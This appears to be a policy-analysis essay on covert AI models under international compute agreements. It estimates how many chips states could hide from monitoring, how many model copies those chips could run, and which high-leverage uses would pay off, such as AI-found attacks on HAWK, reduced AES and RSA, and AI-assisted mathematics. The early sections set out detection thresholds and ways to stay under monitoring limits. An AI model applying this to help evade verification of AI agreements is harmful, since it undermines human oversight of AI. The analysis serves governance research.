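# High-leverage uses of a covert AI model that need only a few running copies

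## Hidden AI models and how many copies hidden chips can run

A covert AI model is one that a state holds and runs in secret, in breach of an international agreement it has joined. So far, such agreements are only proposals. Researchers have drafted several since 2024, mostly to slow or halt the development of AI that could cause a catastrophe, and each would need a way to deal with states that sign and then cheat. The obvious way to cheat is to secretly train a model more powerful than the rules allow. A state could also sign when it already has a powerful model and hide just enough chips to run it on a modest scale.

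Whether that would be worth the risk depends on where the advantage from powerful AI comes from. A small hidden installation could matter a great deal if a single idea is enough, such as a flaw in a rival's cipher or advice that a leader would otherwise have missed. It would matter little if the advantage comes from running very many copies of a model at once across an economy, a military or a research system.

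### Why agreements count chips

A trained model is a file containing a very long list of numbers called parameters. Kimi K3, the flagship model of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* from the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis. At about four bits each, they take up roughly 1.5 terabytes. A file that size fits on an ordinary hard drive, so no inspector can count every such file in a country.

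Chips are easier to count because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an Existential Risk Observatory study of enforcement, lists the bottlenecks: the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Proposed agreements therefore focus on hardware. They set a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, and aim to monitor every group of chips above it.

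However a state obtained its secret model, it needs AI chips to run it. The chips have to hold the model's parameters in memory and do a large amount of arithmetic for every word the model produces. The computing power used for this is called inference compute. It is separate from the computing power used to train the model and from experiment compute, which researchers use to test new ideas, for example by training trial models.

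*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, focuses on what it calls large-scale use: thousands of AI chips running for several months. Under its scheme, states would check that declared large-scale uses follow the rules and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues chose this scale so that states could oversee frontier development and mass deployment without intruding on smaller activities. A few copies of a model on a few dozen chips fall outside that scope.

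Some proposals set lower thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, three of which set a processing-speed threshold for licensing or monitoring. The lowest is equivalent to 16 H100s, the Nvidia chip that has become the standard unit of comparison. The other two are 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second, or very roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s.

Hidden compute is the stock of AI chips that a state keeps outside an agreement's monitoring. It is measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same processing power. Analysts usually use this unit for mixed collections of chips.

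### How much could stay hidden

Two estimates from July 2026 give very different answers.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities built without deliberate concealment are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around ten megawatts. Detection degrades sharply below that size. If a state is actively hiding the site, they cannot rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper figure would be difficult to hide. They also use production figures to set a rough ceiling on the number of hidden chips. Public information links 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and much of the rest is probably traceable with more work. That leaves something like a million chips unaccounted for worldwide, across all owners.

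They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single piece of open research, that intelligence agencies may well do better, and that the range under active concealment has not been studied enough.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a much larger estimate. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China put nearly all AI chips under joint audit. The group estimated that if China started a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten essay by a contributor to the scenario, puts the split at 98.5% of existing chips traced and 1.5% possibly hidden, slightly above the top of that interval.

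The two estimates differ mostly because they are for different dates. Koopmanschap and Barten work with the chips that exist now. The AI Futures Project assumes there will be about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, and 1.5 million is about 0.75% of that. The same share of today's roughly 20 million chips, counting each as one H100-equivalent, is about 150,000, with a range from 20,000 to 280,000. That is not far above Koopmanschap and Barten's range.

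The estimates also differ in scope, since one is the size of a single site and the other is everything a country might hold back. The 1.5 million doesn't account for chips that the other side finds after the deal begins; in one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has only about 500,000.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity for research, training and inference was about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents would roughly match what the leading developer had when GPT-4 was its best model, and a stock of 1.5 million would come close to its capacity two years later.

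Even the larger stock of hidden chips would be small compared with what the legal projects of 2029 would have. That small share would put a covert project at a disadvantage in a race against legal developers, but whether it could achieve a result that takes a fixed amount of computing depends on the absolute size of its stock.

### From chips to copies

A model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. A running copy is one instance of the model working on one stream of text, such as an attempt at a proof or a draft of a memo. Copies can share chips, which is the main reason a small stock of chips can run more copies than one might expect.

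All of a model's parameters have to fit in the combined memory of the chips that run it, so a model needs a minimum number of chips to run at a useful speed. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model from the end of 2024, has 671 billion parameters at one byte each, or 671 gigabytes. A standard server of eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, which is slightly too little. The baseline in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100 GPUs* (2025), a set of measurements by engineers who write software for running models, therefore runs one copy on 16 H100s. This is also the strictest monitoring threshold in the proposals.

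Newer models are bigger, but newer chips have more memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Lambda, a company that rents out chips, lists one server of eight Nvidia B200s as the minimum for running it. Kimi K3 is too large to fit on sixteen H100s, and Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more. A stock of 1,000 chips is well above the minimum for any of these models.

Once the parameters are in memory, many copies of the model can share them. To produce one token, the chips have to fetch a large part of the model from memory, which takes most of the time. Fetching it once and using it for two hundred streams of text takes little more time than using it for one. However, each copy writes more slowly as more copies share the chips.

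The number of copies then follows from a short sum:

copies = number of chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy

DeepSeek published figures for one day of its own service in February 2025, when it was running V3 and the related reasoning model R1. According to the copy of those figures in DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), the service occupied an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same processing power but slower links between chips. Those 1,814 chips wrote 168 billion tokens in 24 hours, or 1.94 million a second. That is about 1,070 tokens a second per chip, even though the chips also had to read users' input. Each copy wrote 20 to 22 tokens a second, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). Dividing 1,070 by 21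 gives about 50 copies per chip.

LMSYS got more than this in its tests because it measured writing separately from reading. Each server generated 22,282 tokens a second, or almost 2,800 per chip, with each copy producing a token about every tenth of a second. That is about 250 copies per chip, all slow and working on short texts.

The same hardware can run fewer copies of a larger model. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip Comparison* reports tests of V4 Pro on the H200, a chip with the processing power of an H100 but more memory. About 79 copies ran at once at 19 tokens a second each on what works out to be a single eight-chip server, or about ten copies per chip. The number rose to 117 at 13 tokens a second and fell to 52 at 26.

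Running each copy faster can reduce the number of copies per chip by far more than that. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 116 tokens a second per chip when each copy writes 30 a second. That total includes eight tokens of input for every token of output, so each chip wrote only about 13 tokens a second, which is less than half a copy per chip.

The table works the sum for four sizes of hidden stock, on the assumption that every chip does inference and nothing else.

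| Hidden stock (H100-equivalents) | R1 on H100s, 30 tokens/s per copy, long inputs | V4 Pro on H200s, 19 tokens/s per copy | DeepSeek's 2025 service, 21 tokens/s per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 | 160 | 160 |
| 1,000 | 430 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 4,300 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| 100,000 | 43,000 | 1 million | 5 million |

The top right figure includes a downward correction because DeepSeek spread its model over many servers, which an installation of 16 chips cannot do. In the LMSYS tests, spreading the model out produced 5.2 times as many tokens per chip as the 16-chip baseline, so the calculation for the smallest stock uses about 10 copies per chip instead of 50.

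Ten copies per chip is a reasonable middle figure, but the true number could be ten times higher or more than ten times lower. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* supports a similar figure from company-wide totals. It uses about 480,000 H100-equivalents for the chips OpenAI devoted to inference in 2025, and a rough total of 19 trillion tokens a day for GPT-5. That is around 460 tokens a second per chip, enough for 23 copies running at 20 tokens a second each.

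The range is wide partly because a state with 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents might have either H100s or H200s. Each chip counts as one H100-equivalent because the unit measures processing power and ignores memory. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 tokens a second per H200 when each copy runs at 50 tokens a second, compared with 74 per H100.

Better software can also increase how much a chip produces. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tracked V4 Pro from its release and found that software alone raised output on Nvidia's B200 by a factor of about 1.7 in six weeks. On one AMD chip, where the model had barely worked at first, output rose more than a hundredfold in 26 days. A hidden project with few engineers might miss some of these gains, although much of the software is openly available.

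The number of copies also depends on the model. V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token, and Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion. At the top of that range, each token would take about six times as much arithmetic as with V4 Pro. The leading developers do not publish the sizes of their best models, so outsiders cannot tell where a covert model of that class would fall. Long tasks reduce the number further. The tests behind the higher figures used texts of a few thousand tokens, while a copy that works for days on a proof or a large program must keep far more text in memory, which leaves less room for other copies.

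One copy running around the clock at 20 tokens a second writes 1.7 million tokens a day. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs between 800,000 and 8 million tokens for software tasks that would take a person an eight-hour day. By that measure, a copy does between a fifth of one person's daily work and two people's, on tasks it can do at all. Measured against the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI puts at 240,000 tokens per working day, a copy would equal about seven people. These conversions are rough, and Epoch AI's own estimate for OpenAI, 7 million digital workers, has a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

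"A few copies" is a relative term. Sixteen chips might run enough copies to staff a good-sized research department. A thousand might run 10,000 copies, about as many as all the employees of the frontier AI companies by Epoch AI's rough count. The middle figure for 100,000 chips is a million copies, which is an enormous staff for any single project but very small compared with the world's workforce. Epoch AI likewise says that its figure of 7 million would be too small, as a labour force for the whole economy, to drive explosive growth.

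A state can also get better results from the same model by using more computing power on each task, which is known as inference scaling. It can let each copy work for longer, or have hundreds of copies try the same problem and keep the best answer. For a project that needs one very good idea, this may be a better use of the chips than running many copies on separate tasks.

### Five questions for any case

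The number of copies limits how much thinking a hidden project can do. The value of that thinking varies by field and depends on five questions.

1. How much inference did the result take? Developers and researchers often report this as an API cost, the price of the work at the developer's public rate per token, which is usually more than the cost of the chips. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output for Kimi K3. At that rate, 160 copies on 16 chips would write about $4,000 worth of text a day. A result with an API cost of $100,000 is then within reach of a very small stock in about a month, and one that cost $100 million is not.

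2. Was the answer cheap to check? Some problems let anyone test a proposed solution quickly and at little cost, as when a key either opens a message or fails to. A project can then generate thousands of bad answers and lose nothing but computing time. Where checking takes a laboratory or a war, it has to trust the model's judgement or pay for the test.

3. What follow-on work remained? Between an idea and its effect there may be testing, construction, production and training people to use the result. Extra copies of a model can shorten some of this. They do not supply factories or test sites, and a large programme of follow-on work can also give the secret away.

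4. Does secrecy add value? A state that can read its rival's messages gains more the longer the rival suspects nothing. A medicine is worth about the same whether or not its origin is secret, and a state could have developed it with legal AI and avoided the risk of getting caught.

5. Does the gain survive if rivals have equally strong legal AI? They would be running it on far more chips. They might find the same flaw first and repair it, or make the same discovery a few weeks later. The covert model is worth most if it is clearly stronger than anything the agreement permits, or if the holder needs only a short lead.

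## Codebreaking: Claude's attacks on HAWK and reduced AES

Codebreaking is probably the most favourable case for a small hidden project. Codebreakers can test an attack on a key they already know. Intelligence agencies already intercept and store other countries' traffic, so a successful attack needs little further work.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, released in July 2026 by Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives some of the best figures on what this kind of codebreaking costs. It describes two attacks found by the model Claude Mythos Preview. One weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other works against a reduced version of AES, the cipher that protects most of the world's encrypted data. Each cost roughly $100,000 in API usage.

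### A symmetry in HAWK

A digital signature lets a computer verify who sent a message or which website it has reached. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes another. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only someone with the secret key should be able to produce one. A large quantum computer would break most signature schemes in use today, so in 2022 the US standards agency NIST asked cryptographers for more schemes that could resist such an attack. HAWK, one of the submissions, passed two rounds of expert review over two years. In May 2026 it was one of nine candidates to reach the third round, and the only one that used lattices, according to The Hacker News (2026).

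A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper but in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK's public key describes a disguised version of a simple lattice, and the secret key is the transformation that links the two. Finding that transformation is called the lattice isomorphism problem, and HAWK is secure only if the problem is hard.

An automorphism of a lattice, or grid of points, is a transformation that leaves the grid exactly as it was. For example, if you turn a sheet of graph paper by 90 degrees around a point where two lines cross, every other crossing lands where a crossing was before. Every lattice has a trivial automorphism, which swaps each point with the point opposite and doesn't help an attacker. The cryptographers Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a nontrivial one would help a great deal, by reducing the search for HAWK's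 secret key to the search for a short vector in a lattice of about half the dimension. They did not have such an automorphism and said that their result did not affect HAWK as it stood, but Mythos Preview then found one.

The number of operations needed to find a short vector grows exponentially with the dimension, so halving the dimension roughly halves the exponent. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, though an exact halving of the exponent would have given 2^32. The old attack takes about 67 million times as many operations as the new one, and 2^38 operations are not many for a modern computer. Anthropic published code that runs the attack from start to finish.

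HAWK's designers offered HAWK-256 as a target for attackers, and nobody would have used it to protect anything. The two versions meant for real use, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, would still take far too much computation to break. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but it would also remove much of the reason for choosing HAWK over its competitors. The designers had known about the attack since June. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that they withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack.

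Mythos Preview worked on HAWK as a group of running copies that could message each other, use mathematical software and read the published literature. One copy rejected the key idea too early as infeasible, a second found a way to make it work, and after more messages both concluded that the attack was effective. A single copy might well have dropped the idea, but the group did not have to be large. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a specialist in lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checks. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours.

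### Seven rounds of AES

AES has been an American standard since 2001, and few ciphers have had as much scrutiny. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, scrambles each block of data in ten rounds of the same operation. Cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to develop their methods and to estimate the full cipher's security margin. Mythos Preview improved on the best known attack of one type against seven rounds.

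Attacks of this type save time by doing part of the calculation in advance and storing the results in a huge table. The attacker then guesses some unknown values, computes a fingerprint for each guess and looks it up. Earlier attacks had to go through 256 possible values at one stage. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker can skip that guess. The model named this the Möbius Bridge. The new fingerprint takes longer to compute, which cancels part of the gain, but the model also found other savings. The resulting attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, depending on how running time is measured.

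The attack on reduced AES is still completely impractical. Like the work it builds on, it assumes the target will encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice under the same key. At a trillion messages a second, this would take about a hundred times the age of the universe.

The researcher who ran this project contributed even less than the one who worked on HAWK. At first the model made no serious attempt, and its early runs ended with reports that AES was too well studied to yield anything. The researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own agents' instructions to look for new ideas. It made some progress on six rounds, and the researcher asked for seven. Over the next three days Claude produced several hundred million tokens, while the researcher sent only three substantive prompts. In all three, the researcher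 told it to stop looking for easy results or easier targets, and in the last also asked for "proper research". Claude found the Möbius Bridge at the end of those three days. The attack was in its final form a few days later, after a billion tokens of output in total.

Checking the attack took longer. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, and they had to learn a lot of cryptography to do so.

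### From API cost to chips

A billion tokens in about a week is roughly 1,650 tokens a second. At 20 tokens a second per copy, that takes about 80 copies running continuously. The speeds measured for open models roughly indicate how many chips those copies need, and the price gives an upper limit.

| Basis of the estimate | Chips needed for one week |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro's speed on H200s | 9 |
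| The same, with six times as much arithmetic per token | 50 |
| DeepSeek R1's speed on H100s, with long inputs | 130 |
| $100,000 at $3 per chip-hour | 200 |

The last row assumes that an H100 rents for about $3 an hour. At that rate, $100,000 pays for about 33,000 chip-hours, or 200 chips for a week. The actual number of chips was probably lower, since list prices usually exceed the cost of the chips. The HAWK attack cost about the same but took only 60 hours, so the same calculation gives at most 560 chips. The other rows cover a wide range because the size of Mythos Preview is not public.

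Two hundred chips are 2% of 10,000 H100-equivalents, Koopmanschap and Barten's rough limit for reliable detection. A state with 10,000 hidden chips could run 50 searches like the AES one at once, or about 2,600 a year. With 1.5 million, the AI Futures Project's median estimate for 2029, it could run 7,500 at once. The upper limits for both attacks are below the monitoring threshold of roughly 1,000 H100s in one of the proposed agreements. They are well above the strictest threshold, 16 H100s, though the lowest estimate in the table is below that too.

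These sums leave out the cost of obtaining the model and cover only searches that worked. Anthropic has not said how many similar projects failed, though the first AES runs found nothing. Schneier's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) quotes success rates from the abstract of CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks that academics built with Anthropic, mostly from ciphers and other schemes entered in NIST competitions. Five models broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes that already had a known practical attack. Among schemes with no known practical attack, each model broke between 6 and 12 at full strength. One of the five, GLM-5.2, has open weights, so anyone can download it.

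If only one search in a hundred succeeded, a stock of 10,000 chips would still produce about 26 successes a year. But the odds vary by target. A state wants to break the ciphers its rivals use, which are mostly the ones experts have attacked longest. Some of these may have no exploitable flaw, however many chips the state uses to search for one.

### Whether a spy could have used them

Neither of the July attacks would have let anyone read a message or forge a signature in real use, because HAWK was only a candidate and nobody protects data with seven rounds of AES. The other results Anthropic described have the same limitation. For example, Mythos Preview found an attack on 13 rounds of LEA, an international standard for low-power devices, but real devices use at least 24 rounds. The attack recovers a key in under an hour on a desktop computer, while the best earlier attack needed 2^86 operations.

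The HAWK attack also needed little new mathematics. Van Gent and Pulles had published the approach, and the missing step was a symmetry that specialists could have found with tools they already had. The AES attack extended a method with a long history. On this reading, the model's main contribution was to apply known tools for longer and in more combinations than people had. This is encouraging for a hidden project, which can be equally thorough by using more inference compute. It also suggests that rivals with similar models will find the same flaws.

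Thoroughness should help most against public-key systems, which let strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. These systems depend on a few neatly structured mathematical problems that not many people have ever worked on full-time. Ciphers like AES are deliberately messy, which leaves less structure to exploit. The two July results fit this pattern. The attack on HAWK halved its strength, while the AES result sped up an attack that nobody could ever run.

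Anthropic expects human checking to become the bottleneck as models produce more results than experts can review. This is a serious problem for science but a smaller one for a covert project, which can test any attack it can run by picking a random key and seeing whether the attack recovers it. For LEA, this took a few hours. The attacks that people have to check on paper are mostly the ones that need too much computation to run, so they are no use for reading messages. If a state could only just run an attack, it could test it on small keys first, as Anthropic did with HAWK-256, or have the model write a proof that a computer can check, as with the Riemann hypothesis.

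### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

AI had gone further by the end of the year. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that tests of their unreleased models had exposed weaknesses in some of the encryption and signature methods that internet security relies on. Each company had made its discoveries independently. Patching one program would not remove such weaknesses, because they lie in the mathematics and not in the code. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

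US agencies had issued a warning three days earlier, but their accounts of the danger differ. In a joint statement with two other federal bodies, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for American signals intelligence, found no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, it called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) cited experts who, speaking before the joint statement, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. A weakness is not necessarily a practical break, and the companies have not announced a practical break.

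*AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that the companies still haven't disclosed the names of the algorithms, the cost of an attack, or whether it would require a quantum computer. They are also withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries took $100,000 of inference or $100 million.

The announcement shows that AI can find mathematical weaknesses in deployed cryptography. It matters just as much for a covert project that two companies did so separately within a few months. They may have found different weaknesses, but a state with a hidden model no stronger than its rivals' legal ones still could not count on being the only one to know about a weakness it found.

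### Factoring and the computers that nobody counts

Finding an attack and carrying it out can take very different amounts of computing. RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems still in wide use, is a good example. An RSA key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and anyone who can factor the product into those primes can break the key. Most current keys have at least 2,048 bits.

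*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with human cryptographers, found two weaknesses in older 1024-bit RSA keys, one that makes signatures easier to forge and one that makes the keys easier to factor. Keys of 2,048 bits or more are still secure. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports a 3.5-fold cut in computing costs and says that forging a single signature takes four billion queries. If the queries have to go to the device that holds the key, as is usual in attacks like this, the attacker's main problem is access. A device that answered a thousand queries a second would take 46 days to answer them all.

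Two factoring records were broken in September 2026, both with numbers from a list of challenges that the company RSA Security first published in 1991. Eric Lu factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits. According to *New RSA number factored*, a key of that size is about as hard to break as a good cipher with a 74-bit key. Lu has not explained his method beyond a remark about "good old paper and pencil", which Scientific American took to be a joke, so there is no figure for how much computing he used.

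For the second record, Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), the family that includes AI chips. He factored RSA-896, an 896-bit number, in ten days with about 30 GPU-years of computing, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). That is about 1,100 GPUs running continuously. At $3 an hour each, they would have cost nearly $800,000, about eight times the API cost of the attack on HAWK. Claude coordinated the computing but found no new algorithm, as Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) points out.

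An agreement on AI chips would count those GPUs if they were of the data-centre type, but probably not all the other hardware that can do the same work. Fabrice Boudot and colleagues set the previous record in 2020 by factoring an 829-bit number, using about 2,700 core-years on ordinary server processors. Consumer graphics cards can factor too. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* describes a program that factored a 100-digit number in 85 seconds on a gaming card and 51 seconds on an H100. The comparison may not hold for numbers as large as RSA-896, which need a different algorithm and more memory. If it did, fewer than 2,000 gaming cards could replace 1,100 H100s.

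A state could therefore use a few hundred hidden chips to look for an attack and then run it on computers that the agreement doesn't cover. Signals intelligence agencies already own large numbers of computers, so adding more would not look unusual. Extending the agreement to cover ordinary processors would be very hard, because every business and university has them.

However, Ivezic notes that RSA-2048 is still out of reach for conventional computers after both records. A hidden project that wanted to read traffic protected by 2,048-bit keys would need a much better way to factor numbers, and with a good enough one it might not need many computers.

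### How long a secret attack lasts

A secret attack on a cipher keeps its value only while the people using the cipher trust it. During the Second World War, the British read much of the German traffic encrypted with Enigma machines. British commanders often sent a reconnaissance aircraft over a convoy they had already located from decrypted messages, so that the crews would think the aircraft had found them. In February 1942 the U-boat fleet switched to an Enigma with a fourth rotor, and the British could not read most of its messages for about ten months.

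A method that works against many ciphers is worth even more. Differential cryptanalysis is the best-documented example. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks at how the results differ. In a vulnerable cipher, some differences turn up more often than they would by chance, and these reveal parts of the key.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method in 1990. They found that DES, the American encryption standard since 1977, resisted it surprisingly well, although small changes to the design would have made the cipher much weaker. Don Coppersmith, who had helped design DES at IBM, explained in a 1994 paper that IBM had known about the method by 1974 and had built the cipher to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its design reasons secret, because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers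 and reduced the American lead in cryptography.

The secret lasted for about sixteen years, during which people elsewhere designed ciphers without knowing they had to defend against the attack. One was FEAL, released in Japan in 1987, which Biham and Shamir broke with their method. Nobody outside the NSA knows which messages, if any, the agency read this way. But the history shows that a government can keep a general method of attack secret for many years while protecting its own ciphers against it, without telling anyone why.

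This made sense when only a few dozen people in the world might have rediscovered the method. With AI, the number of researchers on each side depends on how many chips it has and how good its model is. Sixteen years now seems far too long to expect. The separate discoveries at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that a lead over a rival with an equally good model might last only months.

A short lead can still be valuable. The NSA has warned that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt once they can, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. A state that did the same could use a new attack on years of stored messages at once. It would not have to keep the attack secret for long afterwards, because its rival cannot re-encrypt copies that others already hold. An attack on signatures, by contrast, loses its value as soon as the old scheme is replaced, because a forgery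 works only while other computers still accept that scheme.

### Defenders can run the same search

One objection is that defenders have the same tools and more chips, so a state that hides 1% of the world's AI chips has to look for a flaw that the owners of the other 99% have missed. HAWK is a good example of how this defense should work. The model found the flaw before anyone depended on the scheme, and the designers withdrew it. Such searches also cost little compared with the value of what they protect. Running a search as expensive as the one on HAWK for each of the 191 tasks in CryptanalysisBench would cost about $19 million.

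After a defender finds a flaw in a cipher, people still have to replace the cipher everywhere, and an attack stays useful until the slowest of them have done so. The response to the December announcement has been fast by the standards of the field. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to quantum-resistant cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, has moved its target from 2029 to 2027. Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use one common type of signature from March 15, 2027, according to BagheeraAltered.

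Governments are slower to replace old cryptography. Under an executive order from June 2026, US agencies have until 2030 to replace the key-agreement methods in their most important systems, until 2031 to replace the signature methods, and until 2035 for everything else, Matishak and Martin report. Some equipment will need new hardware. A hidden project that found a flaw in an old cipher could therefore expect some valuable targets to still be using it years after the public learned of the problem.

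The replacements could also have flaws. In November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind NIST's new standards. It is much faster than any earlier method for very large lattices, but the standards use smaller ones. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, reached a similar view in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel estimates that breaking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, but thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon.

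The panel's advice would make any single secret attack less valuable. It recommends combining two schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a weak scheme quickly. It also urges AI companies to publish their failed attempts. Anthropic reported finding no improvement in conventional attacks on the main lattice systems, and the panel counts Anthropic's findings as real evidence that the more conservative ones are secure. A failed search like this gives defenders confidence, but a spy gets nothing for the money spent on computing.

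All of this assumes that defenders can use models about as strong as the covert one, but an agreement that caps the power of legal models might prevent that. A covert model well above the cap could find flaws that no legal model would find, and it could keep exploiting them for as long as the cap held. An agreement could reduce this risk by letting a supervised group test important ciphers with a stronger model, but it would then have to stop that group from misusing or leaking its findings.

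Governments can also weaken the defence without any treaty. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already made AI companies shut down some of their cryptography research and has proposed rules for future work. Soghoian argues that telling the companies to stop is unwise and will not work. Restrictions like these may keep dangerous methods from spreading, but they also reduce the number of people looking for flaws on the public's behalf, and a state running a hidden model would not follow them.

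## Mathematics: the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A codebreaker has to attack the cipher that the rival uses, whereas mathematicians can drop a problem they can't solve and try another. In 2026, AI models succeeded both on a single chosen problem and by trying many. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, while OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published whatever it solved. A state with a few hidden copies would mostly be in Alpöge's position, because its strategic needs usually determine in advance which problem it has to solve.

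### One problem, chosen in advance

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a simple formula predicts roughly how many there are below any number x. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that this prediction is never wrong by much more than the square root of x. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine the size of the error. It states that every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from one series of zeros that mathematicians already understand. A zero with real part 7/8 would allow an error of around x^(7/8). For x = 10^20, that is about 300 quadrillion, compared with about 10 billion if the hypothesis is true.

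In the first known attempt with AI, in August 2026, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to settle the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a related bound in the process. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the new bound a significant advance on the distribution of primes but said the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October a model at OpenAI proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of fixed width. On November 20, Alpöge released a full proof of the hypothesis.

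Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that we can no longer explain AI's successes by saying that some famous problems happen to be easy for AI. That could explain many of the earlier successes, but people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, for three decades, as the result to watch for. A week before the proof, he says, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

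Alpöge works at Anthropic and, unlike the researcher behind the HAWK attack, is an expert in the relevant field, number theory. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Neither he nor Anthropic has published a fuller account of who did what, or said how long the work took or how many agents and tokens it used. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) complains that Alpöge glosses over the computing power, which is central to understanding how the proof was possible.

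### How Lean checked the proof

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, rather than a paper in English. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written by hand. Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof takes up more than 250,000 pages.

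Nobody has to read those pages to know that the proof is right. In Lean, a fairly small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier steps or from a few basic axioms. People only need to check that the final statement means what it should. Here, that statement is two lines long and was already in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, where experts had vetted it.

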